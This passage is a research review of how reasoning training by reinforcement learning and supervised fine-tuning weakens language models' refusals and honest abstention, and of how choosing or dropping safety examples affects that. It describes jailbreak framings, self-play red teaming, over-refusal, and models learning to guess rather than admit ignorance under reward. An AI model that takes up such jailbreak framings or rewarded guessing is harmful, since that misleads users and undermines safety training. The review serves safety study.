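The average covers a chosen group of layers. On the smaller model, applying the penalty to seven layers failed because the shift persisted in later ones, so the researchers extended it to 14. With the penalty, the smaller model fulfilled 10.0% of harmful requests and the larger one 11.3%, no more than before fine-tuning. Their science scores ended two to four points below where they started.

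The penalty needs no safety examples in the training mix, although finding the safety direction takes 520 pairs of responses. Limiting drift preserved safety in place of maintenance examples, as it did with learning without forgetting in Alssum and colleagues' experiments.

### Does RLVR keep safety intact?

Reinforcement learning on the same kinds of problems seems to do less harm. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared six models trained by RLVR on mathematics or code, and two trained by SFT on traces, with the models they started from. The test used 1,418 harmful requests from five datasets. On average, the rate of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR and rose by 24.8 points after SFT. The researchers conclude that RLVR can improve reasoning while maintaining safety.

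The average hides a split between the models. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on the largest dataset, 1,000 requests from BeaverTails.

| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR on mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR on mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR on mathematics | 26.1 | 28.2 |
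| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on code | 14.3 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on mathematics | 14.3 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR on mathematics | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT on traces (OpenThinker) | 9.9 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT on traces (s1.1) | 9.9 | 50.3 |

On this dataset, all of the improvement comes from Qwen2.5-Math, which already answered most harmful requests and so had little safety to lose. Harmful answers became more common in the other four RLVR runs. Most of these increases could be chance, but the 32-billion-parameter model's rise from 9.9% to 15.7% is too large for that. The damage was limited, since that model's rates on the four smaller datasets rose or fell by at most 2.5 points. Still, for models that had already learned to refuse, which matter most here, the results suggest a small loss of safety.

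SFT reduced the safety of the same 32-billion-parameter model far more than RLVR did, but it also improved the model's mathematics far more. The starting model scored 13.3% on AIME 2024. RLVR raised this to 16.7%, and the two SFT runs reached 60.0% and 53.3%. A run that barely changes a model's mathematics has less opportunity to change its refusals, so a fair comparison would use runs in which the model learned similar amounts.

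### What the safety theorem leaves out

Cho and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that RLVR preserves safety. It treats a model's response to a prompt as a choice among possible paths, such as refusing or complying. If training balances reward against a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model, the ideal result is:

- new probability of a path = old probability × exp(reward ÷ β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1

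The exponential weights each path. The change in the safety rate on a prompt equals the covariance between a path's safety and its weight, divided by the average weight. If reward and safety are statistically independent on that prompt, the covariance is zero and the safety rate stays the same.

Suppose a model refuses a request for pipe bomb instructions 99% of the time. A program that checks mathematics gives both refusing and complying a reward of zero, so both weights are 1 and nothing changes. If a badly designed reward instead gives 1 for complying, and β is 0.1, complying gets a weight of about 22,000 and its probability rises from 1% to 99.6%. The theorem is useful as a warning against rewards of that kind.

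The theorem is much less informative about drift. Its proof finds the ideal policy by solving a separate problem for each prompt, so the probabilities for one prompt depend only on that prompt's own rewards. This would be correct for a model that kept a separate table of answers for each prompt. Drift arises because a real model uses the same weights for all prompts, and the theorem leaves out this effect. The penalty does not account for the effect either, because the penalty is averaged over the training prompts, which are mathematics or code problems.

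The paper also gives a worst-case bound for prompts where reward and safety are related, but the bound is too loose to be useful for penalties as weak as those in its own experiments (β of 0.0001 and 0.001). Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p, and each path either always succeeds or always fails. With such weak penalties, the ideal policy puts almost all its probability on the successful paths, and the bound on the change in safety is about √(1/p − 1). At p = 0.5 this is about 1, so the bound doesn't rule out the share of safe responses falling from 100% to zero.

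### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

General research on forgetting offers a better explanation for the small losses. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either SFT or GRPO with dozens of settings. At the same score on the new task, the GRPO models kept nearly all their earlier skills, while the SFT models lost much more. The GRPO runs had no explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model, so such a penalty can't explain the difference. The tests covered knowledge, common sense, instruction following and coding, so the result applies to refusals only by analogy.

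The proposed reason is that reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning the model learns from its own answers. It raises the probability of some answers the model already gives, whereas SFT pulls the model towards answers that someone else wrote. Shenfeld and colleagues illustrated this with a small network that had learned to recognise digits and clothing. Its new task was to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit. If the network already classified a 4 as a 4, reinforcement learning could leave that answer unchanged, but SFT with an arbitrarily chosen label might train it to output 2.

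Models forgot more the further their output probabilities on the new task moved from the starting model's, as measured by KL divergence. This distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in the language models. When the researchers chose correct supervised labels that were as close as possible to the network's existing answers, SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the choice of target answers mattered more than the training algorithm.

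A later paper, *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026), disputes parts of this account. It found that much of the forgetting in SFT came from aggressive settings, especially high learning rates. With the settings that maximised its chemistry score, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 36.8 points on chemistry questions but lost 8.5 points on earlier abilities. With gentler settings, it gained 34.6 points and lost 1.4. Joshi and colleagues also reran an earlier comparison in which SFT had caused more forgetting than GRPO. With gentler settings, SFT matched GRPO's score on the new task with essentially no forgetting.

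This study is more directly about safety, because two of the nine categories of earlier ability it tested were refusing harmful prompts and resisting jailbreaks. Most of the losses came from tests that require written answers, a group that includes both safety tests. On-policy training still had an advantage on one task, bar exam questions. After training on them, SFT gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9, while an on-policy method that learns from the model's own answers gained 26.7 and lost 5.4.

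Distance from the starting model also doesn't always predict forgetting. In a small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two training methods moved a model almost equally far, by a different measure of distance, but one kept 95% of its earlier performance and the other 83%. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's internal circuits than SFT did, even where KL divergence did not show that it had stayed closer to the original. For robot models, *Preserving Foundational Capabilities in Flow-Matching VLAs through Conservative SFT* (2026) credits clipping, which GRPO also uses, with limiting forgetting. Reinforcement learning without clipping caused severe forgetting, as did plain SFT.

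The source of the supervised answers probably also matters. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that learning from a large Qwen model's traces caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model. Traces from a model of the same family are presumably closer to what the learner would have written itself, which fits the explanation in *RL's Razor*.

### Are the refusals gone or only suppressed?

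Reasoning training does not seem to erase refusals, because a reminder in the prompt can bring some of them back. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two reasoning models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. On JailbreakBench, the models answered 33% and 45% of harmful requests. Adding a few examples of safe behaviour to the prompt cut these rates to 17% and 23%. It also cut both models' accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 11 points, which the researchers took as a sign that reasoning and refusing compete.

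To test this, they removed the parts of each network that mattered most for reasoning but not for safe responses. Harmful answers became clearly rarer, while removing a random 20% of the network made no difference. They conclude that reasoning training masks the original safety behaviour without removing it. But the procedure spared the parts that matter for safe responses, so it favoured refusals by design. The cut-down models may also have scored as safe because their answers were useless.

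Their repair method, SafeReAct, trains a small set of added weights. The training makes the model's internal states on harmful prompts resemble those of the cut-down version when it is given a reminder to be safe, and keeps its states on reasoning problems as they were. After 300 training steps, the share of harmful JailbreakBench requests answered fell from between 23% and 45% to 0% or 1% in four models. Accuracy on two mathematics tests fell by at most two points, and refusals of harmless requests rose by at most two points on the models tested.

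Such a quick recovery is easier to explain if the models still had most of what they needed to refuse. This explanation fits Guo, Chen and colleagues' finding that ten safety examples could undo the damage from a short fine-tuning run. Zhu and colleagues found that a simple classifier reading the fine-tuned models' internal states could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones with 98% accuracy. Other research places the failure at the end of the reasoning trace, where signs of an intended refusal suddenly fade (the "refusal cliff").

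Li and colleagues note, however, that the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did not start from safety-aligned models, so they may have had little safety training to mask. OpenThinker-7B is a better test because it did start from an aligned model, and SafeReAct cut its rate on JailbreakBench from 43% to 0%. SafeReAct does train on harmful prompts, though not on written refusals, so this result shows that a little safety data can restore refusals, but not whether they would have survived without any.

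### Sorting the possible causes

If missing safety data were the main problem, restoring it should help. Latif and colleagues tested this on VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model that gave unsafe responses to 15.4% of harmful requests, compared with 10.5% for the Qwen model it came from. After they trained it by GRPO on 800 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones, the rate fell only to 15.2%. Before this training, the model had already answered 583 of the 800 harmful prompts safely when sampled once on each. Training also included an instruction to refuse harmful requests, which the test left out. Both facts suggest that many of the prompts were too easy to give GRPO much of a signal.

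Another method lowered the rate to 9.9% with only 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. It makes 30 copies of the model with small random changes, scores their answers, and moves the model's weights towards the copies that scored better while pulling them back towards their original values. The two runs used different data and numbers of responses, so they don't show which method is better. They are evidence against the idea that a model becomes safe again as soon as safety prompts return to the training pool.

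Supervised training on reasoning traces is linked to the largest safety losses, both in Zhu and colleagues' smaller Qwen models and in the two 32-billion-parameter models that Cho and colleagues tested. It is unclear how much of this comes from imitating another model and how much from high learning rates or from learning more. One way to find out would be to train two copies of a model at the same learning rate, one on its own correct traces and one on another model's, until they reach the same mathematics score, and then test how often each refuses harmful requests.

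The effect of thinking mode is hard to separate from that of training on supervised traces, because imitating traces also teaches a model to think at length about harmful requests. In Zhu and colleagues' fine-tuned models, harmful answers occurred mainly in responses with long traces. With the safety penalty, the 3-billion-parameter model gave fewer harmful answers when it thought at length, while the 7-billion-parameter model thought at length less often. Part of the larger model's recovery may therefore come from avoiding long thinking rather than from becoming safer when it thinks at length.

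A learned habit of completing tasks is the least tested explanation. Latif and colleagues consider it plausible that completing tasks conflicts with refusing, but they do not claim to have shown that this conflict causes the loss of safety. Their audit includes a suggestive comparison of five Olmo 3 models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, each on a different kind of task. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the SORRY-Bench requests. The rate was 10.3% after training on instruction following, 20.2% on a mixture of tasks, 25.7% on code, 35.1% on mathematics and 55.7% on general chat.

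None of these five models went through the SFT stage that taught Instruct and Think to refuse, yet their unsafe rates differ by a factor of more than five. The behaviour that the reward favours must therefore matter a great deal, however much safety data there is. A habit of always giving a helpful answer would do the most harm in general chat, where the reward presumably favours answers over refusals. The comparison with the base model is only rough because that model received its prompts in a different format. Some of the low rates may reflect poor answers instead of refusals. If the habit is real, it should also make models less willing to admit that they don't know something, which is a separate question about honesty.

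## Can the easy safety examples be dropped without loss?

There is good evidence that a model can do without many of its easiest training examples. Toneva and colleagues (2019) recorded each time an image classifier forgot an image during training, meaning that it went from labelling the image correctly to labelling it wrongly. The classifiers learned many images once and never forgot them, and removing a large share of those images barely affected accuracy on new ones. Sorscher and colleagues (2022) found that it is best to keep the hard examples when data is plentiful, because the easy ones mostly repeat each other, and to keep the easy examples when data is scarce, because they show the general pattern most clearly. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026) proves a version of this rule for simple models, where "plentiful" means many examples relative to the number of input features.

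Dropping the easy examples could make safety training sets much smaller. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) sampled four verdicts per example from a model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, and all four were right for 85% of the training examples. Further training on the difficult examples brought only a marginal improvement, so those weren't especially valuable either. The study tested classification, not refusal.

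The pruning research doesn't show whether a behaviour survives later training on different material. The image classifiers kept training on the rest of the same dataset and were tested on images from the same source, but a chatbot's refusals have to last through later training on mathematics and code. Qin and colleagues also point out that Toneva and colleagues' definition of forgetting relies on one right-or-wrong check per example. If a prompt goes from eight correct rollouts out of eight to six, a single check will miss the change three times in four.

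### Why hard examples might be enough

Suppose a jailbreak asks for pipe bomb instructions as dialogue in a film script. To refuse, the model has to recognize the harmful request inside the script and then decline it. A blunt request needs only the second step, so training on the jailbreak should also maintain refusal of the blunt request. In the drift formula, this means the two refusals should have similar gradients. We call this the substitution argument.

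Research on models' internal states gives some support to the idea that easy safety examples can be dropped without loss. *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier evidence that a single direction in those states often controls refusal. If every refusal depended on that direction, any refusal example could help to maintain it. But Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results after supervised replay suggest that a model can learn more than one way to refuse.

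A model trained on jailbreaks could also learn to refuse their format rather than the harmful requests inside them. If nearly every film script in its safety data hides a harmful request, it can succeed in training by refusing all film scripts, which doesn't teach it to refuse blunt requests. This probably happens to some extent, because after Gupta and colleagues trained Llama on jailbreaks alone, it refused most harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks.

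*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that models trained by RLVR on hard mathematics problems gradually forgot easy ones. Long training reduced average accuracy, although it could raise the chance of getting at least one right answer in several attempts. That can be a reasonable trade in mathematics, where a checker can pick out the right answer. For refusals it would be a pure loss, because an attacker can also try several times and needs only one harmful answer. But the analogy may be too pessimistic, because a hard mathematics problem may need a different method from an easy one, whereas a jailbreak and a blunt request both call for a refusal.

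Easy examples may also reduce forgetting, regardless of what they teach. In *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025) gave more weight to fine-tuning examples on which the original model already had a low loss, which keeps the model closer to its starting point. When they trained Google's Gemma 2 2B on mathematics, accuracy on grade-school problems was 0.8% lower than with ordinary fine-tuning, but the method preserved 5.4% more accuracy on the model's earlier abilities.

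A difficulty filter on mathematics data does roughly the reverse, by concentrating training on problems the model doesn't yet handle. It could therefore increase the drift in refusals even if it removes no safety examples. Sanyal and colleagues used supervised training and did not test safety, so this remains a conjecture.

### The hardest jailbreaks against a random half

Gupta and colleagues provide the best evidence on substitution in safety training. Their training pool for Llama-3-8B-Instruct was the 2,388 adversarial prompts that had produced both safe and harmful answers. For each prompt, they picked one of the model's own safe answers as the target.

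One run trained on the half of the pool with the highest rates of harmful answers (at least about 9%), and another trained on a random half. To limit over-refusal, both runs alternated these prompts with an equal number of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. A control run used only ordinary harmless prompts. The researchers then repeated the experiment on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with a new pool based on that model's failures.

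Results in the table are percentages. The jailbreaks and the jailbreak-like harmless prompts come from WildJailbreak, and the plainly harmful requests come from the ClearHarm test set.

| Training | 8B: ASR, jailbreaks | 8B: ASR, plain requests | 8B: over-refusal, jailbreak-like | 3B: ASR, jailbreaks | 3B: ASR, plain requests | 3B: over-refusal, jailbreak-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 11.5 | 1.1 | 22.4 | 20.1 | 8.0 | 14.3 |
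| Harmless prompts only | 13.6 | 8.1 | 30.5 | 15.7 | 16.6 | 15.2 |
| Hardest half, mixed | 5.1 | 0.1 | 49.0 | 3.4 | 0.0 | 66.2 |
| Random half, mixed | 7.9 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 6.8 | 1.7 | 52.4 |

Both halves left out the prompts that never produced a harmful answer, so the comparison can't show the effect of dropping fully mastered prompts, but it gives some evidence about nearly mastered ones. About 31% of the prompts in the 8-billion-parameter model's pool produced a harmful answer in at most three of 64 rollouts. A filter using eight rollouts would count such a prompt as mastered between 68% and 88% of the time. The random half contained roughly 370 of these prompts and the hardest half contained none, so the hardest half resembles a filtered dataset.

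Leaving out the nearly mastered jailbreaks did not visibly weaken the refusal of plain requests. All the harmful training prompts were disguised, yet training on either half brought the attack success rate on plain requests close to zero. This supports the substitution argument, because the models got better at refusing plain requests by practising on jailbreaks alone.

The control run suggests that refusals of plain harmful requests needed some kind of maintenance. Training the larger model on harmless prompts alone multiplied the odds of a harmful answer to a plain request by about eight, but raised the odds for jailbreaks by only a fifth. On the smaller model, the attack success rate doubled on plain requests and fell on jailbreaks. The easiest refusals therefore weakened most, which is a reason not to assume that developers can safely stop training a behaviour once a model has mastered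 it.

After training on the hardest half, the larger model refused 49.0% of harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks, compared with 30.0% after training on the random half. Gupta and colleagues suggest that easier jailbreaks may help a model learn a finer distinction between disguised harm and harmless role-play. A simpler explanation is that the hardest half made the model more likely to refuse anything resembling a jailbreak, which would account for both its lower attack success rate and its higher over-refusal. On ordinary harmless prompts, training on the hardest half led to fewer refusals than the random half on the larger model (14.3% against 16.7%) but more on the smaller one (19.0% against 13.7%).

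The conditions also favoured substitution. Half of the training examples were harmful prompts with safe answers, whereas safety tasks make up 5% of the reinforcement learning mixture for Beam's alignment version. No mathematics or code training followed that could have weakened the refusals. Each result comes from one random seed, and the hardest-half run presented its prompts in order of difficulty, so the two runs differed in the order of their examples as well as in which examples they used.

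### Plain refusals from every topic

The topics of the remaining examples could matter as much as their difficulty. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) sorted the 2,483 examples in Bianchi and colleagues' safety dataset by whether the instruction was harmful and whether the response was a refusal. They then added 50 examples of one type at a time to 20,000 general instructions. Refusals of harmful instructions made the trained model safest. In a typical example, the user asks for steps to steal from Starbucks and the response declines.

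Their method, behaviour-aware sampling, keeps only these refusals and takes equal numbers from each category of harm. The table compares it with random sampling from the whole safety dataset, using attack success rates in percent on SALAD-Bench, a test that includes disguised requests. Without any safety examples, the rate was about 58%.

| Safety examples added | Random choice | Refusals spread over categories |
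|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7 | 46.9 |
| 100 | 38.7 | 31.4 |
| 150 | 27.4 | 20.4 |
| 250 | 14.4 | 11.9 |
| 500 | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 6.3 |

Choosing better examples helped most in small sets, but adding more examples helped more. Going from 150 to 500 random examples lowered the rate by 19 points, while better selection at 150 lowered it by 7. But over-refusal rose as the sets grew.

Behaviour-aware sampling doesn't check whether the model already refuses a request. Many of the examples it keeps are blunt requests that a safety-trained model would already refuse, so a difficulty filter would remove them. The main experiment can't show whether a safety-trained model still needs these examples. It used LLaMA 2 7B, apparently the version without safety training, so the examples taught the model to refuse.

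Pham and colleagues also tested instruction-tuned models. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 had a harm score of 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 4 with 100 behaviour-aware safety examples, and 0.83 with 100 random ones. This comes closer to testing whether models keep safety behaviour they have already learned, but neither set of examples was chosen according to what the model had already mastered.

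A difficulty filter could narrow the range of topics without anyone intending it. If a model always refuses requests about weapons but sometimes reveals private data, the filter will gradually turn a general safety set into one about privacy. Pham and colleagues' results offer modest evidence that breadth is worth keeping. Spreading 150 examples across categories, without limiting them to refusals, cut the attack success rate from 27.4% to 23.4%, a difference not much larger than the uncertainty in the random baseline.

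### Refusals that fail at the last step

Yin and colleagues select examples by looking inside the model. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from a reasoning model's internal state whether it was going to refuse. In poorly aligned models, the predicted probability of refusal rose as the model reasoned about a harmful request and then levelled off. It dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer, a pattern they call the refusal cliff. Their selection rule scores each training example by the size of the drop:

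- misalignment score = highest refusal probability during the reasoning − refusal probability at the end

If the probe gives 0.9 during the reasoning and 0.2 at the end, the score is 0.7. The researchers fine-tuned two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on the 700 highest-scoring examples from a safety dataset of 40,000. They compared this with training on the full dataset and on two smaller sets of examples flagged as unsafe, one by keywords and the other by the judge model Llama Guard. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

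| Training set | Examples | 8B, JailbreakBench | 7B, JailbreakBench | 8B, WildJailbreak | 7B, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0 | 31.2 | 19.0 | 38.0 |
| Full dataset | 40,000 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Flagged by keywords | 21,566 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| Flagged by Llama Guard | 5,616 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| Largest refusal cliff | 700 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

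The 700 examples produced most of the improvement and did less damage to general knowledge. The two models lost 1.0 and 0.7 points on MMLU-Pro, a demanding knowledge test, compared with 2.0 and 2.5 with the full dataset. It is unclear how much the selection rule contributed, because the comparison has no run on 700 random examples. A few hundred ordinary refusals might have done nearly as well, since Guo, Chen and colleagues needed only ten to undo the damage from a short fine-tuning run.

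The Llama Guard set may be more informative about difficulty filters. The judge was probably assessing the models' own answers, in which case this set kept their failures and dropped the 86% of examples they already handled. Attack success rates were slightly but consistently higher than with the full dataset, by 0.5 to 4.5 points. The increase may come from losing the easy examples or simply from training on far fewer examples.

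These selection rules can treat the same request very differently. The table applies each rule to five kinds of harmful request. The pass-rate filter in the second column uses eight rollouts and keeps only groups with both safe and unsafe answers.

| Request | Pass-rate filter | Gupta's hardest half | Pham's sampling | Yin's refusal cliff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt request, always refused | Drops | Drops | Can keep | Drops |
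| Jailbreak that works 2% of the time | Usually drops | Drops | Can keep | Usually drops |
| Jailbreak that works half the time | Keeps | Keeps | Can keep | Keeps if the cliff is large |
| Jailbreak that always works, harm recognised in the reasoning | Drops | Drops | Can keep | Keeps |
| Jailbreak that always works, harm never recognised | Drops | Drops | Can keep | Drops |

Only Pham and colleagues' rule can keep examples of a refusal the model has already mastered, because it doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. A good result for the refusal cliff is therefore evidence for training on suppressed refusals, but little evidence about whether a pass-rate filter is safe.

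### Replaying only the failures

Some developers deliberately stop practising a prompt once the model handles it. In *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train one model as both attacker and defender. Given a harmful goal, the model writes a jailbreak and then responds to it, and a judge scores the response. If the defender's reward is too low, the jailbreak goes into a pool for replay. The software chooses prompts from this pool by priority:

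- priority = (1 − latest reward) + c × √(ln N ÷ (n + 1))

Here N is the number of prompts in the pool, n is the number of times the software has replayed this prompt, and c is a constant. The first term favours prompts that the model handles badly, and the second favours those the software has rarely replayed. After each replay, the software updates the reward and deletes the prompt if the reward has reached a threshold. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's buffer, by contrast, admitted only prompts that the starting model already handled.

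Replaying failures made the models safer. Averaged over six kinds of attack, the attack success rate was 5.1% without replay and 2.0% with it on Qwen2.5-7B, 4.6% and 2.1% on Llama 3 8B, and 6.5% and 5.3% on a Mistral model. No run kept the deleted prompts for comparison, so these results don't show that the models still handle those prompts safely.

Self-play offers some protection against such slips that an ordinary difficulty filter on a fixed dataset does not. The attacker earns a reward for any prompt that works, so if blunt requests began to succeed, it could learn to write them and the defender would train on them again.

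The supervised safety training described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* combines the two approaches. In each round, Reflection trained a model, searched for prompts that made it answer harmfully or refuse needlessly, and added the prompts that worked to the next round's data. The dataset also contains direct harmful requests and covers every area of harm in the company's policy. Beam is therefore trained on easy refusals in the supervised stage, even though the later reinforcement learning drops the safety tasks it handles reliably.

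### Teaching a refusal and keeping one

Most of these experiments start with a behaviour that the model lacks or performs unreliably, and end soon after the model has learned it. They therefore test whether training can teach or repair a behaviour. A few hundred well-chosen examples may be enough to teach a refusal but not enough to preserve it through thousands of later updates on other tasks.

*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* includes a comparison that comes closer to testing whether a model maintains a behaviour, though the behaviour is answering harmless requests. Before safety training, Qwen3-8B refused only 0.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, so it had nearly mastered this behaviour. The researchers then trained it by reinforcement learning on harmful and harmless prompts. Their full method applies a KL penalty to the harmless prompts only. Over-refusal rose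 to 1.2% with the penalty and to 6.6% without it.

The harmless prompts stayed in training in both runs, so their rewards alone did not fully maintain the behaviour. The penalty made up most of the shortfall. A filter that dropped mastered harmless prompts from that pipeline would therefore have removed some useful signal. But the pressure towards refusal came from the safety training, not from mathematics or code.

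The same method trains the model to imitate a safe reference answer to every harmful prompt, including prompts it already refuses. Removing this imitation training raised the average error on four safety tests, including XSTest, from 1.88% to 4.68%. Losing the reference answers for already-refused prompts probably explains little of this increase, because about half of the rollout groups in plain GRPO training were entirely unsafe, and the reference answers would have helped most with those.

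Automatic data selection can drop safety data altogether. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed layers from small language models, which damaged many abilities, and then used short trial runs to plan how to divide a repair budget of one million tokens. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the plan included no safety data. The repaired model refused 50% of unsafe prompts, compared with 97% for the original.

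The overall safety score barely fell despite this loss, because it averages the refusal rate on unsafe prompts with the answer rate on harmless ones. The original model refused 51% of the harmless prompts and the repaired model refused 6%, which almost offset the loss and left the score at 99% of the original. Removing layers had already damaged the refusals, so this experiment tested whether they could be repaired, and it applies to maintaining them only by analogy. But a difficulty filter that relied on such a score could also miss a loss of refusals and treat safety as solved.

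### Has anyone removed only the mastered examples?

No published experiment appears to take a safety-trained model, drop only the safety examples it has mastered, continue training on other tasks, and then compare its safety with that of a run that kept those examples. Gupta and colleagues' comparison comes closest because it varies the difficulty of the safety examples while holding their number fixed. However, it includes no fully mastered prompts and no later training.

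Developers already apply the filter to safety data without such a test. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) first teaches a reasoning model safe answers by supervised training, then removes prompts with difficulty scores of 0 or 1 before reinforcement learning. For its 4- and 7-billion-parameter models, it takes 400 harmful prompts from those that remain and adds 220 harmless ones. It justifies the filter with a proof that the removed prompts have zero advantage. The proof is correct for the next update, but it doesn't establish whether the model will still refuse those prompts after several hundred more updates.

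Other experiments do not isolate the effect of dropping easy examples. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) compares GRPO on 5,000 mixed safety and general prompts with GRPO on 5,000 general prompts alone. The second run lacks hard safety prompts as well as easy ones, and has no safety reward, so the comparison can measure only the value of including any safety prompts. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that reusing a small portion of the safety training data in later training helps prevent forgetting, but it does not separate easy examples from hard ones.

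A direct test would also need more measurements than safety studies usually make, because a model that has mastered refusal already refuses almost every harmful request. If the model trained with the easy examples answered 1% of blunt harmful requests and the model trained without them answered 2%, researchers would need about 2,300 independent responses from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With the 240 requests that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used, they would have the same chance of detecting a difference only if the second model answered about 5.5% or more.

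## Does honesty decay in the same way?

A program that checks mathematics answers gives zero for both refusing a pipe bomb request and complying with it, so refusals can weaken only through drift. But it gives zero for "I don't know" and 1 for a lucky guess, so training rewards guessing over admitting ignorance. If honesty falls after reasoning training, the reward may be the cause even if no examples were dropped.

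Researchers have measured three kinds of honesty. The first is abstention, which *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) defines as not answering a question directly, for instance by admitting ignorance or pointing out that the question lacks a key detail. The second is calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated model that is 80% confident in each of 100 answers gets about 80 right. The third is standing by a correct answer when the user makes a false claim. Abandoning the answer is a form of sycophancy, which also includes flattery and echoing the user's opinions.

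### What a guess is worth

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing an answer correctly. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, guessing has an expected reward of 0.1, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining, however small the chance of success. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that four widely used benchmarks have the same flaw, since none gives credit for abstaining.

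A penalty of λ for wrong answers changes the expected reward for answering to p − (1 − p)λ, where p is the chance of being right. Answering then beats abstaining only if p is above λ ÷ (1 + λ).

| Score for a wrong answer | Expected reward of a 10% guess | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0% |
| −0.11 | 0 | 10% |
| −1 | −0.80 | 50% |
| −4.5 | −3.95 | 82% |

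In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models by GRPO on short factual questions, with no penalty for wrong answers. Abstention fell to zero in both models, from 32.5% of test questions for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 6.0% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Accuracy rose from 23.0% to 37.0% for Qwen and from 38.7% to 56.3% for Llama. Qwen's rate of wrong answers also rose, from 44.5% to 63.0%, while Llama, which had rarely abstained, gave fewer wrong answers.

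The models practised the same kind of question that the test used, so this can be explained without drift from unrelated material. Supervised training on the correct answers also cut abstention to zero. Every target in that training was an answer, even for questions on which the model would have been right to abstain.

Penalising wrong answers can cause the opposite failure, in which a model abstains on questions it could answer. When Gao and colleagues scored wrong answers −1, their Qwen model abstained on 83.0% of questions and its accuracy fell to 11.9%. Early in training, many rollout groups contained only wrong answers and abstentions, and every such group made abstention more likely. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, found that within ten updates of training with a penalty, a 1.5-billion-parameter model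 stopped answering questions it could still solve. False claims of ignorance are the counterpart of over-refusal, so a test of abstention needs answerable questions too.

GRPO can also cancel the effect of the developer's chosen penalty for wrong answers, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap between rewards. If one of eight rollouts answers and seven abstain, a wrong answer discourages answering exactly as much as a right one encourages it, whether the penalty is 1 or 4.5. Che and colleagues show that once answers become this rare, the model learns to answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%, even if the developer intended a threshold of 82%.

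### Putting unanswerable problems back

Training that rewards correct answers can't reward a lucky guess on a question that has no answer, but a model can still learn to guess on answerable problems and then do the same on unanswerable ones. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this by training four models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. In every prompt, they invited the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that reply on 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems (UMWP) before training and on 8% afterwards.

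In a second run, they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for example by deleting a fact that the solution needs. Only "I don't know" earned a reward on these problems. The table compares the results of the two runs, in percent. SelfAware contains unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, and GSM8K contains answerable school mathematics problems.

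| Model | UMWP abstention, ordinary training | UMWP abstention, with 10% | SelfAware abstention, ordinary training | SelfAware abstention, with 10% | GSM8K accuracy, ordinary training | GSM8K accuracy, with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 81 | 1 | 94 | 90 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 | 85 | 9 | 99 | 90 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 | 4 | 16 | 35 | 80 | 80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 | 79 | 1 | 70 | 83 | 79 |

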